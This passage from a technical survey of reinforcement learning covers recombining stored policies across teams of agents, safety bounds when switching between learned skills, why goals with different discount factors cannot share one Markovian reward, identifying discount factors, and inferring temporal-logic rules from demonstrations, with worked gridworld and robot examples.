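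The argument requires the new reward to be a weighted sum of the stored features, and the dynamics and discount factor to be the same as during learning. It also assumes that the successor features are accurate and that a single decision-maker controls every action. Even then, it guarantees only that the recombined policy does no worse than the stored policies, so if they all do badly on the new task, it may too.

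### When each member of a team chooses separately

Zhao and Li study agents that share a task, each applying the same method to its own library. Their smallest example has two robots, two rounds and two actions, 0 and 1. Each robot's points depend only on its own action and the current round, but the second round differs depending on whether the robots chose the same action in the first.

| Points for each action | Robot 1: 0 | Robot 1: 1 | Robot 2: 0 | Robot 2: 1 |
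|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Second round, if first choices matched | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Second round, if first choices differed | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

The library holds two joint policies. In the better one, robot 1 starts with action 0 and robot 2 with action 1, and both then take action 0. This earns 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287 points. The other joint policy earns 213.

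Robot 1's stored values are based on robot 2 starting with action 1, as it does in both joint policies. Action 0 would then be worth 33 + 101 = 134 points to robot 1, and action 1 would be worth 84. Robot 2's values are based on robot 1 starting with action 0, which would make action 0 worth 56 + 119 = 175 points to robot 2 and action 1 worth 153. Both robots therefore start with action 0, and robot 1 earns 33 + 60 = 93 points instead of the expected 134. The team earns 268 points, less than its better stored policy would have earned.

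The abstract of Zhao and Li describes such results as "strictly worse than every policy in the library", but they prove only that the team can do worse than the best stored policy. In this example, 268 is still better than 213. But doing worse than the best stored policy is enough to break the single-robot guarantee.

This happens because each robot's stored values are based on how its teammate used to behave. A single robot can switch policies without changing its environment, but teammates are part of each other's environment, so when they all switch at once, all their stored values can become out of date. A single controller that chooses for both robots from the same library reaches the best possible total, 321.

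Zhao and Li prove that separate choices are safe if two requirements both hold. *Value validity* means that the stored values remain correct for the team's new behaviour, and *selection alignment* means that the agents can reach the best joint actions by choosing separately. Alignment can fail when two robots meet in a corridor. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but because these options are equally good, robots that choose separately may pick different sides and block each other. In the table example, each situation has only one best pair of actions, so alignment holds and only validity fails.

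Validity is certain when each agent's movements depend only on its own actions and the reward splits into a separate part for each agent. Otherwise the team can use a simpler rule, where all members switch together to the same stored joint policy. Zhao and Li prove that this rule never does worse than any joint policy in the library. But it can't handle a task that gives each agent a different goal, because the team can only use combinations it has already stored.

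They compared the two rules in a gridworld where two agents valued the same area. When both tried to enter the same cell, one was blocked with some probability and lost 2 points. The scores below are team totals over 40 steps.

| Probability of a block | Agents choose separately | Team switches together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.8 | 31.5 |
| 0.25 | 30.0 | 31.4 |
| 0.5 | 21.0 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 31.2 |

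Without blocking, agents that chose separately did better than a team that switched together, because they could form combinations that the library didn't contain. Their score fell sharply as blocking became more likely. With five agents and blocking certain to occur, they scored −37, compared with 47 for the team that switched together.

Besides outdated values, a missing feature may also have contributed to this collapse. The features did not include the collision penalty, so no stored value took it into account, which would break the single-robot theorem as well. The missing penalty also broke the supposedly safe rule. When the researchers added a stored policy that sent both agents to the contested area, the team that switched together chose it and scored 7.1, although the library still contained policies worth 31.2. The guarantee that Zhao and Li call unconditional therefore holds only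 for rewards that the stored features can express.

Their own method trains a selector that chooses which stored policy each agent follows, based on the whole situation. They tested it on simulated traffic signals at 196 intersections in a Manhattan street grid, where queues at one junction spill back to the previous one. In one task all the intersections shared a goal, and in the other each had its own weights for queues, waiting times, traffic pressure and speed.

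| Task and method | Score | Completed trips | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal, separate choices | 2,009 | 368 | 10.4 s |
| Shared goal, switching together | 1,993 | 356 | 12.0 s |
| Shared goal, trained selector | 2,165 | 518 | 6.6 s |
| Different goals, separate choices | 1,515 | 337 | 8.6 s |
| Different goals, switching together | 1,527 | 352 | 8.5 s |
| Different goals, trained selector | 1,650 | 483 | 5.5 s |

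The selector was clearly better on both tasks. The two fixed rules scored almost the same, and Zhao and Li do not claim that either beats the other. The traffic test therefore supports training a selector, but it does not show that separate choices fail badly in a real road network. The selector has no proven guarantee of its own. Its training starts from separate choices and is meant only to improve on them, but in the gridworld without blocking it scored 38.4, slightly below their 38.8.

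### A higher score can still break a rule

Even when the never-worse theorem applies, it covers only the total reward. On the six-tile floor, suppose the library holds a single policy, which takes the dry route from the starting tile. If the robot is placed in the water, this policy drives it right, to the charger. A new task gives 1 point for reaching the charger and has no penalty for water, with γ = 0.9.

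From the starting tile, the stored policy is worth 0.729. Moving right and then following the stored policy is worth 0.9, so generalised policy improvement moves the robot right. The value increases, as the theorem guarantees, but the robot now enters the water on every run, which it never did when it followed the stored policy from the starting tile.

The robot gets wet because it can take an action that its stored policy would not have taken. A stricter method lets the robot choose which stored policy to follow, but not depart from that policy's actions. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) uses this method with skills learned by asking people which of two recorded runs they prefer. The people have different goals, such as reaching different corners of a map, but all prefer safe runs to unsafe ones.

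The method infers a hidden variable that stands for each person's goal and trains a policy whose behaviour depends on that variable, so each value gives a different skill. The skills then stay fixed while a higher-level policy learns to choose among them for a new task whose reward does not account for safety.

Lin and Brown bound the expected number of safety violations in a run:

expected violations ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₘ) / K ≤ mδ / K

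Here m is the number of stretches in the run, each controlled by one skill. Each δᵢ is a skill's shortfall from the best policy for the preferences it was trained on, and δ is the largest of these. K is the penalty for each violation under those preferences. In the worst case, a skill's entire shortfall comes from violations. Each violation adds at least K to the shortfall, so the skill commits at most δᵢ/K violations on average.

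With δ = 2 and K = 100, a run that uses five skills in turn has at most 0.1 expected violations. Unlike the never-worse theorem, this limits violations directly, and a high task reward cannot offset them. But the limit grows with the number of switches. In Lin and Brown's implementation, the robot can switch at every step, so the limit for a 500-step run could be as high as 10 expected violations.

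The bound also depends on the condition for chaining. A skill's shortfall is averaged over its own complete runs, but the proof uses the same figure for a stretch that begins wherever another skill stopped. A skill that is safe from its usual starting states may be unsafe from the states where another skill stops. Even a perfect skill can stay safe only if there is still a safe way to continue when it takes over. For example, if one skill passes a post on the left and another passes it on the right, a fast robot that alternates between them may head straight for the post until it is too late for either to steer away.

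Limits on a total are even harder to preserve. Lin and Brown give an example with two steps and a total cost limit of 1. One skill incurs a cost of 1 on the first step and nothing on the second, while the other does the reverse. Each skill alone stays within the limit, but a robot that switches from the first skill to the second after one step incurs a total cost of 2. Using one skill for the whole run preserves the limit but prevents the robot from combining skills within a task.

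In tests in six simulated environments with computer-generated preferences, the method's two versions had, on average, 2% and 3% as many violations as a policy trained on the task reward alone. They earned 92% and 93% of the reward of a method that was given the true safety rule. Training on the equally weighted sum of the task reward and a single reward learned from all the comparisons led to 5% as many violations and earned 82% of the reward.

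The gap was larger when one goal accounted for ten times as many comparisons as each of the others. Averaged over a range of weights, adding rewards then led to 45% as many violations as ignoring safety, while switching between skills led to 3–4%. In a navigation task where the robot had to avoid six randomly placed hazards, the two versions of the switching method still led to 7% and 17% as many violations as the policy that ignored safety.

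## Work and play: two goals that together need memory

The methods described so far for adding rewards and recombining policies use the same discount factor for every part. But goals can differ in urgency. A hot meal loses most of its value if it arrives a day late, while a repaired roof is worth almost as much next week. Silviu Pitis proved in 2023 that when two goals have different discount factors, no single Markovian reward can in general express their combination, even if each goal has its own Markovian reward.

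### Planning to work tomorrow

In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play, and nothing else about its situation changes. A day of play gives 0.5 points with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work gives 0.3 points with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent tries to maximize the sum of the two discounted totals.

| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00 |
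| Always work | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20 |

The agent's best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow, which scores 3.20. A second day of play would lower the total to 3.18. But if the agent recalculates tomorrow, counting delays from the new day, the best plan is again to play once and then work. An agent that recalculates every day therefore always plays and ends with 1.00, the lowest total in the table.

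To earn 3.20, the agent has to know whether it has already had its day of play. Predicting its own behaviour would not help, because playing today earns 0.2 more than working today whatever the agent does later, unless today's choice affects that later behaviour. Choosing at random would not help either, because an agent that plays with probability q each day earns 3 − 2q on average, which is never more than 3.00.

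A different Markovian reward cannot replace that knowledge, because no choice of rewards or discount factors can make "play once, then work" the only best plan. If playing is a best choice today and the situation never changes, it is also a best choice tomorrow, so always playing is at least as good as playing once.

The agent's preference reverses because play loses value faster than work. A day of play today is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but if both are a day away, play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27.

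People can show similar reversals with a single goal. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of joining a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising −16, and the benefits 30. The person uses a form of hyperbolic discounting, dividing the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. Beforehand, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. Once they are at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

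Exponential discounting, which multiplies by the same factor at every step, is the only kind that never causes such reversals. The sum of work and play is not discounted exponentially, even though each goal is. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes a method that exploits this by combining value functions with different discount factors to approximate hyperbolic discounting. In economics, Jackson and Yariv ask in *Collective Dynamic Choice: The Necessity of Time Inconsistency* (2012) whether committees, firms and households can combine their members' preferences and still act consistently over time.

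### The axioms and the proof

Pitis's theorem starts from axioms about rational preferences. Four of them come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under uncertainty:

- The agent can compare any two options, even if only to find them equally good.
- Its preferences never run in a circle.
- If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C.
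- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Under further axioms, options the agent can't reach do not affect its preferences, and events in the very distant future hardly matter. If the agent prefers one plan for tomorrow, it must still prefer that plan when tomorrow comes. Its preferences about the future must also depend only on the current state, not on how it got there. The last axiom is that if two options are equally good for every separate goal, they are equally good for the combination.

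With these axioms, each goal has a reward R and a discount factor γ. The value of taking an action and then following a plan Π is

V₁(action, then Π) = R₁ + γ₁V₁(Π)

V₂(action, then Π) = R₂ + γ₂V₂(Π)

The last axiom then makes the combined value V a weighted sum of the two. This step follows economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem on combining the preferences of a group. To keep the formulas short, let V₁ and V₂ include their weights, so that V = V₁ + V₂.

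Suppose the combination also had a Markovian reward R, with a discount factor γ. Then

V(action, then Π) = R + γV(Π)

Now compare two plans that could follow the same action. Let D₁ be the difference between their values for the first goal, and D₂ the difference for the second. The immediate rewards cancel, leaving

γ(D₁ + D₂) = γ₁D₁ + γ₂D₂

If the plans differ only in their value for the first goal, D₂ is zero and γ must equal γ₁, and if they differ only in their value for the second, γ must equal γ₂. Both can hold only if the two goals share a discount factor. The argument still holds if discount factors depend on the state and action, since the two goals would need the same discount factor for each state and action.

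In the work-and-play example, "play once, then work" beats "always work" by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. After a day's delay, the difference is 0.25 − 0.27 = −0.02. A single discount factor could account for both differences only if it were −0.02 / 0.2 = −0.1.

A designer must therefore drop at least one axiom. Dropping consistency over time produces the agent that always plays. The designer could instead make both goals use a discount factor of 0.9, but this would misrepresent play, and the agent would still play every day because 0.5 is more than 0.3. Pitis drops the requirement that the combined preferences ignore the past.

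### Adding one number per goal

To fix this, the agent stores a weight for each goal and multiplies it by that goal's discount factor after each day. Both weights start at 1. On the first day, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent plays. The weights then fall to 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, and the agent works. Play's weight keeps falling faster, so the agent works from then on and earns a discounted total of 3.20.

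An ordinary reinforcement learning program can use this rule if the state includes the weights. In this example, the state only needs their ratio, m, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 each day. With a reward of 0.5m for play, 0.3 for work and a shared discount factor of 0.9, every plan gets the same total as before. The reward is Markovian again because m is part of the state. The method needs only one number per goal rather than a full record of the agent's choices.

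*Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1991) had already established the form of the solution for sums of rewards with different discount factors. It proved that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy depends only on the state and the time step, and after a certain point only on the state. "Play once, then work" is such a policy. According to the same paper, policies that ignore the time step may not come close to the best total.

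Pitis's repair makes the agent consistent, but it also lets work, the more slowly discounted goal, dominate. After ten days, a day of play would have to give about 107 points instead of 0.5 before the agent chose it over work. The result also depends on when the count begins. If a restart sets the weights back to 1 every morning, the agent plays every day again. Where goals belong to successive generations, the old weights may also seem unfair to later generations. Pitis therefore suggests an alternative, "historical discounting", which gives up some consistency over time for fairness between generations.

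### What Markovian rewards can express

Memory can be necessary even with a single discount factor. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they found tasks that no Markovian reward can express. One example is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

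In a smaller example, a robot must pass through two doors, keeping to the left at one and to the right at the other. Suppose a Markovian reward makes both acceptable routes optimal. Because left-then-right is optimal, right must be at least as good as left at the second door. Because right-then-left is also optimal, left must be at least as good as right there. The two sides are therefore equally good at the second door and, by the same argument, at the first. So left-then-left is also optimal, although it fails the task.

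Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no suitable reward, even if the designer can also choose the discount factor. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task in a known environment or proves that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. Even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

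These results bear on the *reward hypothesis*, associated with the computer scientist Richard Sutton. It holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that such a reward can represent "different trade-offs over time", among other things (quoted in *Scalar reward is not enough*, 2021). The work-and-play agent can make its trade-off with a single reward, but only if that reward depends on the past.

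Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when the hypothesis is true for Markovian rewards. Preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and one more, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It says that putting the same event t before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every pair of futures. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if their value u has the form

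u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where h is whatever follows t. The proof also exists in a form that a computer can check. The work-and-play preferences break the fifth axiom, because a day's delay would need a factor of −0.1 for the pair of plans above. Bowling and colleagues show that tasks like the two doors break it as well.

Their theorem supports the hypothesis if one accepts the axioms as part of what "goal" means. They argue that human inconsistency does not refute it, because people can have rational goals and pursue them badly. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that this definition excludes goals that a person regards as impossible to compare, or as too different in kind to trade off against each other.

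The axioms also exclude some ordinary safety rules. For example, a robot may have to keep its chance of getting wet at or below 10%. Route A earns 1 point and is always dry. Route B earns 3 points but gets the robot wet 20% of the time, so the designer prefers A. Now suppose the robot flips a coin each time to decide whether to take its route or stay parked and earn nothing. Route B then gets it wet 10% of the time and earns 1.5 points on average, while route A earns 0.5. Both now obey the rule, so the designer prefers B. This reversal breaks the axiom about coin flips. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and argue that such constraints do not always count as goals in their sense.

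Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that when several rewards have the same discount factor, a Markovian reward can rank all policies as the designer wants only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Except in degenerate cases, no Markovian reward can therefore express the goal of giving one reward absolute priority, maximising the lowest total, or maximising one total once another reaches a threshold. When the discount factors differ, Pitis's theorem shows that even a weighted sum may not be expressible as a Markovian reward.

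These limits apply when a reward must rank every policy. A Markovian reward can make any one policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. On the six-tile floor, a large enough water penalty makes the dry route best. But Skalse and Abate note that training seldom finds the best policy in complex environments, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

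They also consider rules about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". A designer who knows the environment can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them. But adding a one-way ramp changes the list, so no fixed reward works in every environment. Like a vehicle's inevitable-failure set, this list depends on the dynamics and has to be recomputed when they change.

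### Why demonstrations seldom reveal the discount factor

These theorems hold regardless of where a reward came from, so a designer who writes 0.5 and 0.3 by hand has the same problem as a learner that infers them. The designer at least knows the discount factors, which Pitis's repair uses to update the weights.

A learner often cannot identify the discount factors from demonstrations. Suppose one expert demonstrates only the work goal and works every day. Discount factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 all explain this behaviour. The choice matters once an engineer adds the play goal and the memory, because the best plan then has one day of play if the discount factor for work is 0.9, two if it is 0.8, and three if it is 0.6.

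Imperfect experts do not solve the problem. For experts who follow the entropy model, setting v to zero in the formula of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch gives a reward that fits any policy π:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s)

This reward gives every state a value of zero, so the discount factor has no effect and the same choices fit any discount factor. Economists call this problem "dynamic discrete choice", and Rawat and Rust (2026) compare it with inverse reinforcement learning in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) describes earlier work proving that choices alone cannot separate the discount factor from current payoffs without further restrictions on preferences.

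One useful restriction is that some variable affects the future but not today's payoff. For someone deciding whether to buy a games console, this might be the expected quality of future games. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) shows that such a restriction generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, though not always to one.

*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) instead uses changes in behaviour over time. A firm whose contract is about to end has less reason to repair a machine than one with years left. Comparing repair choices on two dates for machines in the same condition removes the immediate payoff, and adding a third date can remove the unknown value of the future. In the paper's example, the log-odds of repairing a machine in good condition rise by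 0.1057 between the first two dates. The other choices and the known rates of wear imply that this rise is 0.1321 times the discount factor, so the discount factor is 0.80.

This method requires the firm's behaviour to change over time while payoffs and wear rates stay the same. If the firm's choice probabilities never change, every discount factor fits, as with the expert who works every day. The method can also need a lot of data. In one of Liu and Lin's simulations, where the true discount factor was 0.8, the typical error was still 0.055 after a million runs.

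Guessing the discount factor is risky because a wrong one can lead to a reward with the wrong best policies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved this for nearly all the models of demonstrators it studied, but suggested that a small error would presumably do little harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found that even a slight error can do serious harm in models that leave shaping terms undetermined, because those terms can be of any size. This is a worst-case result, and a particular learner may do better.

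People may not have a constant discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that when demonstrators discount hyperbolically, or in any other non-exponential way, inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough of the reward to identify the right policy.

Demonstrations of the combined task can mislead a Markovian learner too. If an expert plays on the first of 20 days and works on the rest, the learner's data contain the same situation 20 times, with play chosen once. The learner can only model this as a random 5% chance of playing each day.

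### What the enlarged-state reply assumes

One could reply that history-dependence is a fault in the description of the state, not in rewards, because the designer can add the relevant past to the state. Abel and colleagues partly share this view. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, they suggest using their algorithm to detect when a state description leaves out something the task needs. An early paper, *Rewarding Behaviors*, automated this step of adding the past to the state. The designer writes the rewarded behaviour as a formula about past events, and the program adds the memory needed to evaluate it.

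Bowling and colleagues show how far the reply can go. If preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a history-dependent reward always exists. It is the change in the value of the whole history when a new event is added:

r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h)

Adding memory handles the work-and-play task, the two doors and many forms of caution about risk. For example, someone may prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing. A robot can follow that preference over a long run if its state includes the points it has earned so far. But more memory does not help with the limit on the chance of getting wet, because that limit breaks one of the four axioms.

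The general formula may require a complete record of the past, which Bowling and colleagues note may be too much for any real agent or observer to process. A compact version like Pitis's weights is possible only when someone knows what to record. Adding to the state can also make learning harder because, as *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) notes, it can change the optimisation problem the algorithm must solve.

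A learner has to infer which past events to record, but the demonstrations it learns from may leave those events out. If they begin on the second day, the work-and-play expert seems always to work, and the data contain no sign that it played on the first day.

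## Inferring a rule from five demonstrations

A learner that does not know which past events matter can search for a rule that refers to them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues did this in the gridworld where a learned reward had sent the robot into lava. They gave the robot the rule "recharge and avoid lava" by hand. It had to infer from the operator's five demonstrations alone that it must also dry off after stepping in water.

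Each specification gives a run a score of 1 if the run satisfies it and 0 if not. The score for "A and B" is therefore the minimum of the two scores, for "A or B" the maximum, and for "A implies B" max(1 − A, B).

### Reading the rule

The missing requirement, "do not recharge while wet", looks like this in symbols:

H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown))

Yellow tiles are chargers, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry the robot. The signs ∧, ¬ and ⇒ mean "and", "not" and "implies". P means "at least once so far", H means "at every step so far" and S means "since". "¬blue S brown" means that the robot has visited a drying tile and has not touched water since. The whole formula means that whenever the robot is on a charger and has ever been in water, it must have dried off since it last touched water.

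Four routes across the six-tile floor, with the drying mat in the top-left corner, show how the parts work together.

| Route to the charger | P blue | ¬blue S brown | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mat, then along the dry row | No | Yes | Met |
| Water, back to the mat, then along the dry row | Yes | Yes | Met |
| Mat, then through the water | Yes | No | Broken |
| Water, then up and around, missing the mat | Yes | No | Broken |

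The second and third routes visit the same kinds of tile in a different order, and only the second is acceptable. A robot that never moves also meets the inferred rule, because it is never on a charger. Only the hand-written rule requires it to recharge.

An equivalent formula is H((¬brown S blue) ⇒ ¬yellow). Here "¬brown S blue" means "wet", so the formula means that a wet robot is never on a charger.

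### Comparing the demonstrator with chance

The method decides which rule the operator had in mind by comparing how often the demonstrations satisfy each rule with how often random actions would. Let p be the demonstrator's success rate and q the success rate of random actions. Like maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method spreads probability over trajectories as evenly as the known averages allow, and here the only known average is p.

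The model therefore starts with the probability of each trajectory under random actions and rescales all the successful ones by the same factor. Their total has to rise from q to p, so that factor is p/q. The failed ones have to go from 1 − q to 1 − p, so their factor is (1 − p)/(1 − q). If k out of n demonstrations satisfy the rule, it makes the demonstrations more probable than random behaviour does by a factor of

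(p/q)ᵏ × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The learner estimates p as k/n. If all five demonstrations satisfy a rule that random actions satisfy 10% of the time, the factor is (1/0.1)⁵, or 100,000. If random actions satisfied the rule 90% of the time, the factor would be only 1.7, because five successes would be unremarkable. If four of the five demonstrations satisfied the 10% rule, the factor would be 8⁴ × (0.2/0.9), or about 910. The method can therefore tolerate a failed demonstration without anyone labelling it as a failure.

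The formula also gives 100,000 for a rule that random actions satisfy 90% of the time and the demonstrator never satisfies. Such demonstrations are evidence for the opposite rule, so the method rejects any rule that the demonstrator satisfies less often than random actions do.

The score still favours strict rules, which can lead to overfitting. An extra requirement that all five demonstrations happen to meet can never lower the score, because it either reduces q or leaves it unchanged. The rule "follow one of these five exact paths" would score higher than every more general rule that accepts all five. The method avoids this overfitting only because its list of candidates excludes such rules.

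### Searching rules in order of strictness

Calculating q is the slow part because it means working out what fraction of all random runs would succeed. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues needed fewer of these calculations because they used the fact that a stricter rule can't be easier to satisfy by chance.

Suppose random actions reach a charger in 20% of runs, reach one without touching lava in 5%, and do both while obeying the drying rule in 1%. If all five demonstrations meet all three requirements, the score is 3,125 for the charger rule alone, 3.2 million with the lava rule added, and 10 billion with all three. The learner didn't need to calculate the first two scores, because a stricter rule that accepts the same demonstrations always scores at least as high.

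The algorithm orders the candidate rules by implication, from one that no run satisfies to one that every run satisfies. It starts with the strictest rule and moves towards more permissive ones. It calculates q for a rule only if that rule accepts more demonstrations than each of the stricter rules next to it.

In the experiment, each candidate joined the known rule to a formula from a small grammar, which gave 930 candidates. Some were strange, such as a requirement to be wet before entering lava. The search took about 95 seconds and calculated q for 172 candidates, or 18%. It recovered exactly the rule "do not recharge while wet".

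The robot could then combine this rule with the one it already had. Any run that scores 1 on the combination reaches a charger, avoids lava and never recharges while wet. This remains true if a charger is removed, because a path through lava scores 0 however long the detour around it is.

### Why slips require a different model

The 2018 formula works when moves always succeed, but otherwise it treats chance outcomes as if the demonstrator could choose them. Suppose a safe route always succeeds and a risky route succeeds half the time. Someone who picks between them at random succeeds in 75% of runs. To describe a demonstrator who succeeds in 90% of runs, the formula multiplies the probability of every successful run by 0.9/0.75, or 1.2. It predicts that the demonstrator takes the safe route 60% of the time and the risky route 40%, and that the risky route succeeds 75% of the time. But the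 risky route succeeds only half the time, so a person who chose this way would succeed in 80% of runs.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia replaced entropy with causal entropy, which measures only the randomness of the demonstrator's choices. Each choice may depend on what has happened so far but not on later slips. In this example, the new model predicts that the demonstrator takes the safe route 80% of the time, which gives the correct success rate, 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9.

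The calculation uses the equations of soft Q-learning with λ = 1 and no discounting, but with the full history in place of the state. A successful run earns a reward of θ at the end. Raising θ raises the predicted success rate, so the algorithm adjusts θ until that rate matches the observed one, which happens here when θ is about 2.8.

The change matters most when a demonstration fails. The old formula gives every failed run the same factor, whatever the robot was trying to do. In one test, the only demonstration showed a robot heading for a charger and failing because of the wind. The old model ranked the true rule, "recharge and avoid lava", below two simpler rules and below having no rule at all. Under the causal model, the true rule was more than three times as likely as any of these alternatives.

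A second test used six demonstrations, one of which failed because the robot kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. Each move had a 1-in-32 chance of a slip. Each score below is the natural logarithm of the demonstrations' probability under a rule divided by their probability under random actions.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Do not recharge while wet | −10 |
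| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and do not recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge and do not recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The full task scored 12 higher than its nearest rival, which makes the demonstrations about 160,000 times as probable under the full task. But two of its three parts scored worse than random behaviour alone. Adding "avoid lava" to "recharge" lowered the score by 1, while adding it to the other two rules together raised the score by 12. A learner that scored each part separately would have rejected rules that belonged to the task. Inferring one part of a specification may therefore require knowing the rest, even though known specifications are easy to combine.

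### Compressing a billion histories

Each step has eight possible outcomes, because there are four moves and each may or may not slip. Ten steps produce more than a billion possible runs. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoided listing them by using a binary decision diagram, a compressed form of the tree of runs.

The diagram merges branches with identical futures, such as two histories that end on the same tile at the same step with the robot wet and no rule broken. It also removes choices that no longer matter. Once the robot has touched lava, the run has failed, so the diagram replaces everything after that point with a single 0. The soft maximum of four equal values is higher than each of them by log 4, so the calculation adds log 4 for each choice of move it skips.

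The diagram for the full task had 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build. Its size grows at most in proportion to the length of the run, as long as the rule needs a fixed amount of memory. A rule that depended on every detail of the past could require an exponentially large diagram. The researchers compared only a few rules that they had chosen, so the experiment does not show how to find good candidates.

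### Finding rules without a list

In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the list of formulas with finite automata. Each automaton reads the tile colours one by one, moves between a few memory states, and accepts or rejects the run based on its final state. There are infinitely many automata, so the search needs guidance on where to look next.

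It gets this from behaviour that the current guess does not explain. Suppose the guess is "recharge and avoid lava", but the demonstrator slips into water and then detours to a drying tile. A robot with the guessed goal would probably have driven straight to the charger. The algorithm labels that direct route as a failure and looks for a small automaton that fits all the labels so far. The automaton has to record contact with water so that it can reject the direct route and still accept dry routes to the charger.

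The algorithm repeats this process, favouring short automata that make the demonstrations likely. It sometimes accepts a worse automaton to escape a local optimum.

When the algorithm started with the information that the task involved recharging and avoiding lava, it found a probable automaton from a single unfinished demonstration in fewer than six attempts. Without that information, but with two complete demonstrations, it took about 15 attempts to infer that touching lava is a permanent failure. The first search took 353 seconds and the second took 542, compared with 820 and 617 for a method that listed automata from smallest to largest.

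The researchers helped the search by deleting plain white tiles from the examples and merging repeated colours, which favoured automata that don't count steps. The learned automata still differed from the true one in places the demonstrations could not test.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) also searches without templates, and combines the search with constraint learning. A genetic algorithm proposes logical constraints, while a reinforcement learner looks for the policy that earns the most reward under them. Cho and colleagues transferred learned constraints to a real robot that put a peg into a shallow hole.

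### The same demonstrations in a hundredth of a second

In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) learned an automaton from the original five demonstrations in less than 0.01 seconds. Their method stores the demonstrations as a tree and merges branches that seem to continue in the same way. It also counts how often the demonstrators took each branch and turns the counts into probabilities, which serve as a record of their preferences.

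The automaton correctly required the robot to reach a charger and to visit a drying tile after getting wet. But it also required the robot to recharge exactly one step after leaving the drying tile, because this happened to occur in every demonstration that included a drying tile. The 2018 grammar had no "next" operator, so it could not express this requirement, whether mistaken or intended.

Merging too many branches causes the opposite error. When Watanabe and colleagues raised the setting that controls merging from 0.4 to 4, the automaton lost the drying rule and required only that the robot reach a charger. They describe choosing this setting as an open problem.

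They solve this by supplying a safety rule by hand. In this example, the robot must avoid lava and, after touching water, must not recharge until it has visited a drying tile or spent ten steps drying in the open. The learner then merges two branches only if they agree on all the history needed to apply the rule. If no demonstration breaks the rule, the finished automaton is guaranteed never to accept an unsafe run. However, the designer has to write down most of what the 2018 method inferred.

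The researchers then used learned automata to plan around other moving agents. Their planner treats the surroundings as an opponent and looks for a strategy that completes the task whatever the opponent does. It also identifies the states from which no such strategy exists. In one task, a simulated underwater robot had to visit a shipwreck and catch a moving school of fish. It succeeded in all 1,000 runs against randomly chosen behaviour, and its costs stayed within the predicted limits.

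Planning took much longer than learning. In a recharging task with a pedestrian, the planner took 210 seconds to compute the possible trade-offs between the robot's costs and the demonstrators' preferences, and another 88 seconds to produce the strategies. In a game with two agents to chase, the first step took 1,627 seconds.

### Asking about the runs that would settle it

Asking whether the robot may wait for a moment between drying and recharging would have exposed the false one-step requirement. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) automates this kind of question. Its learner keeps every formula that fits the answers so far and finds a run that its best guess and another of these formulas classify differently. It then asks a teacher whether the run is acceptable, and either answer eliminates at least one formula.

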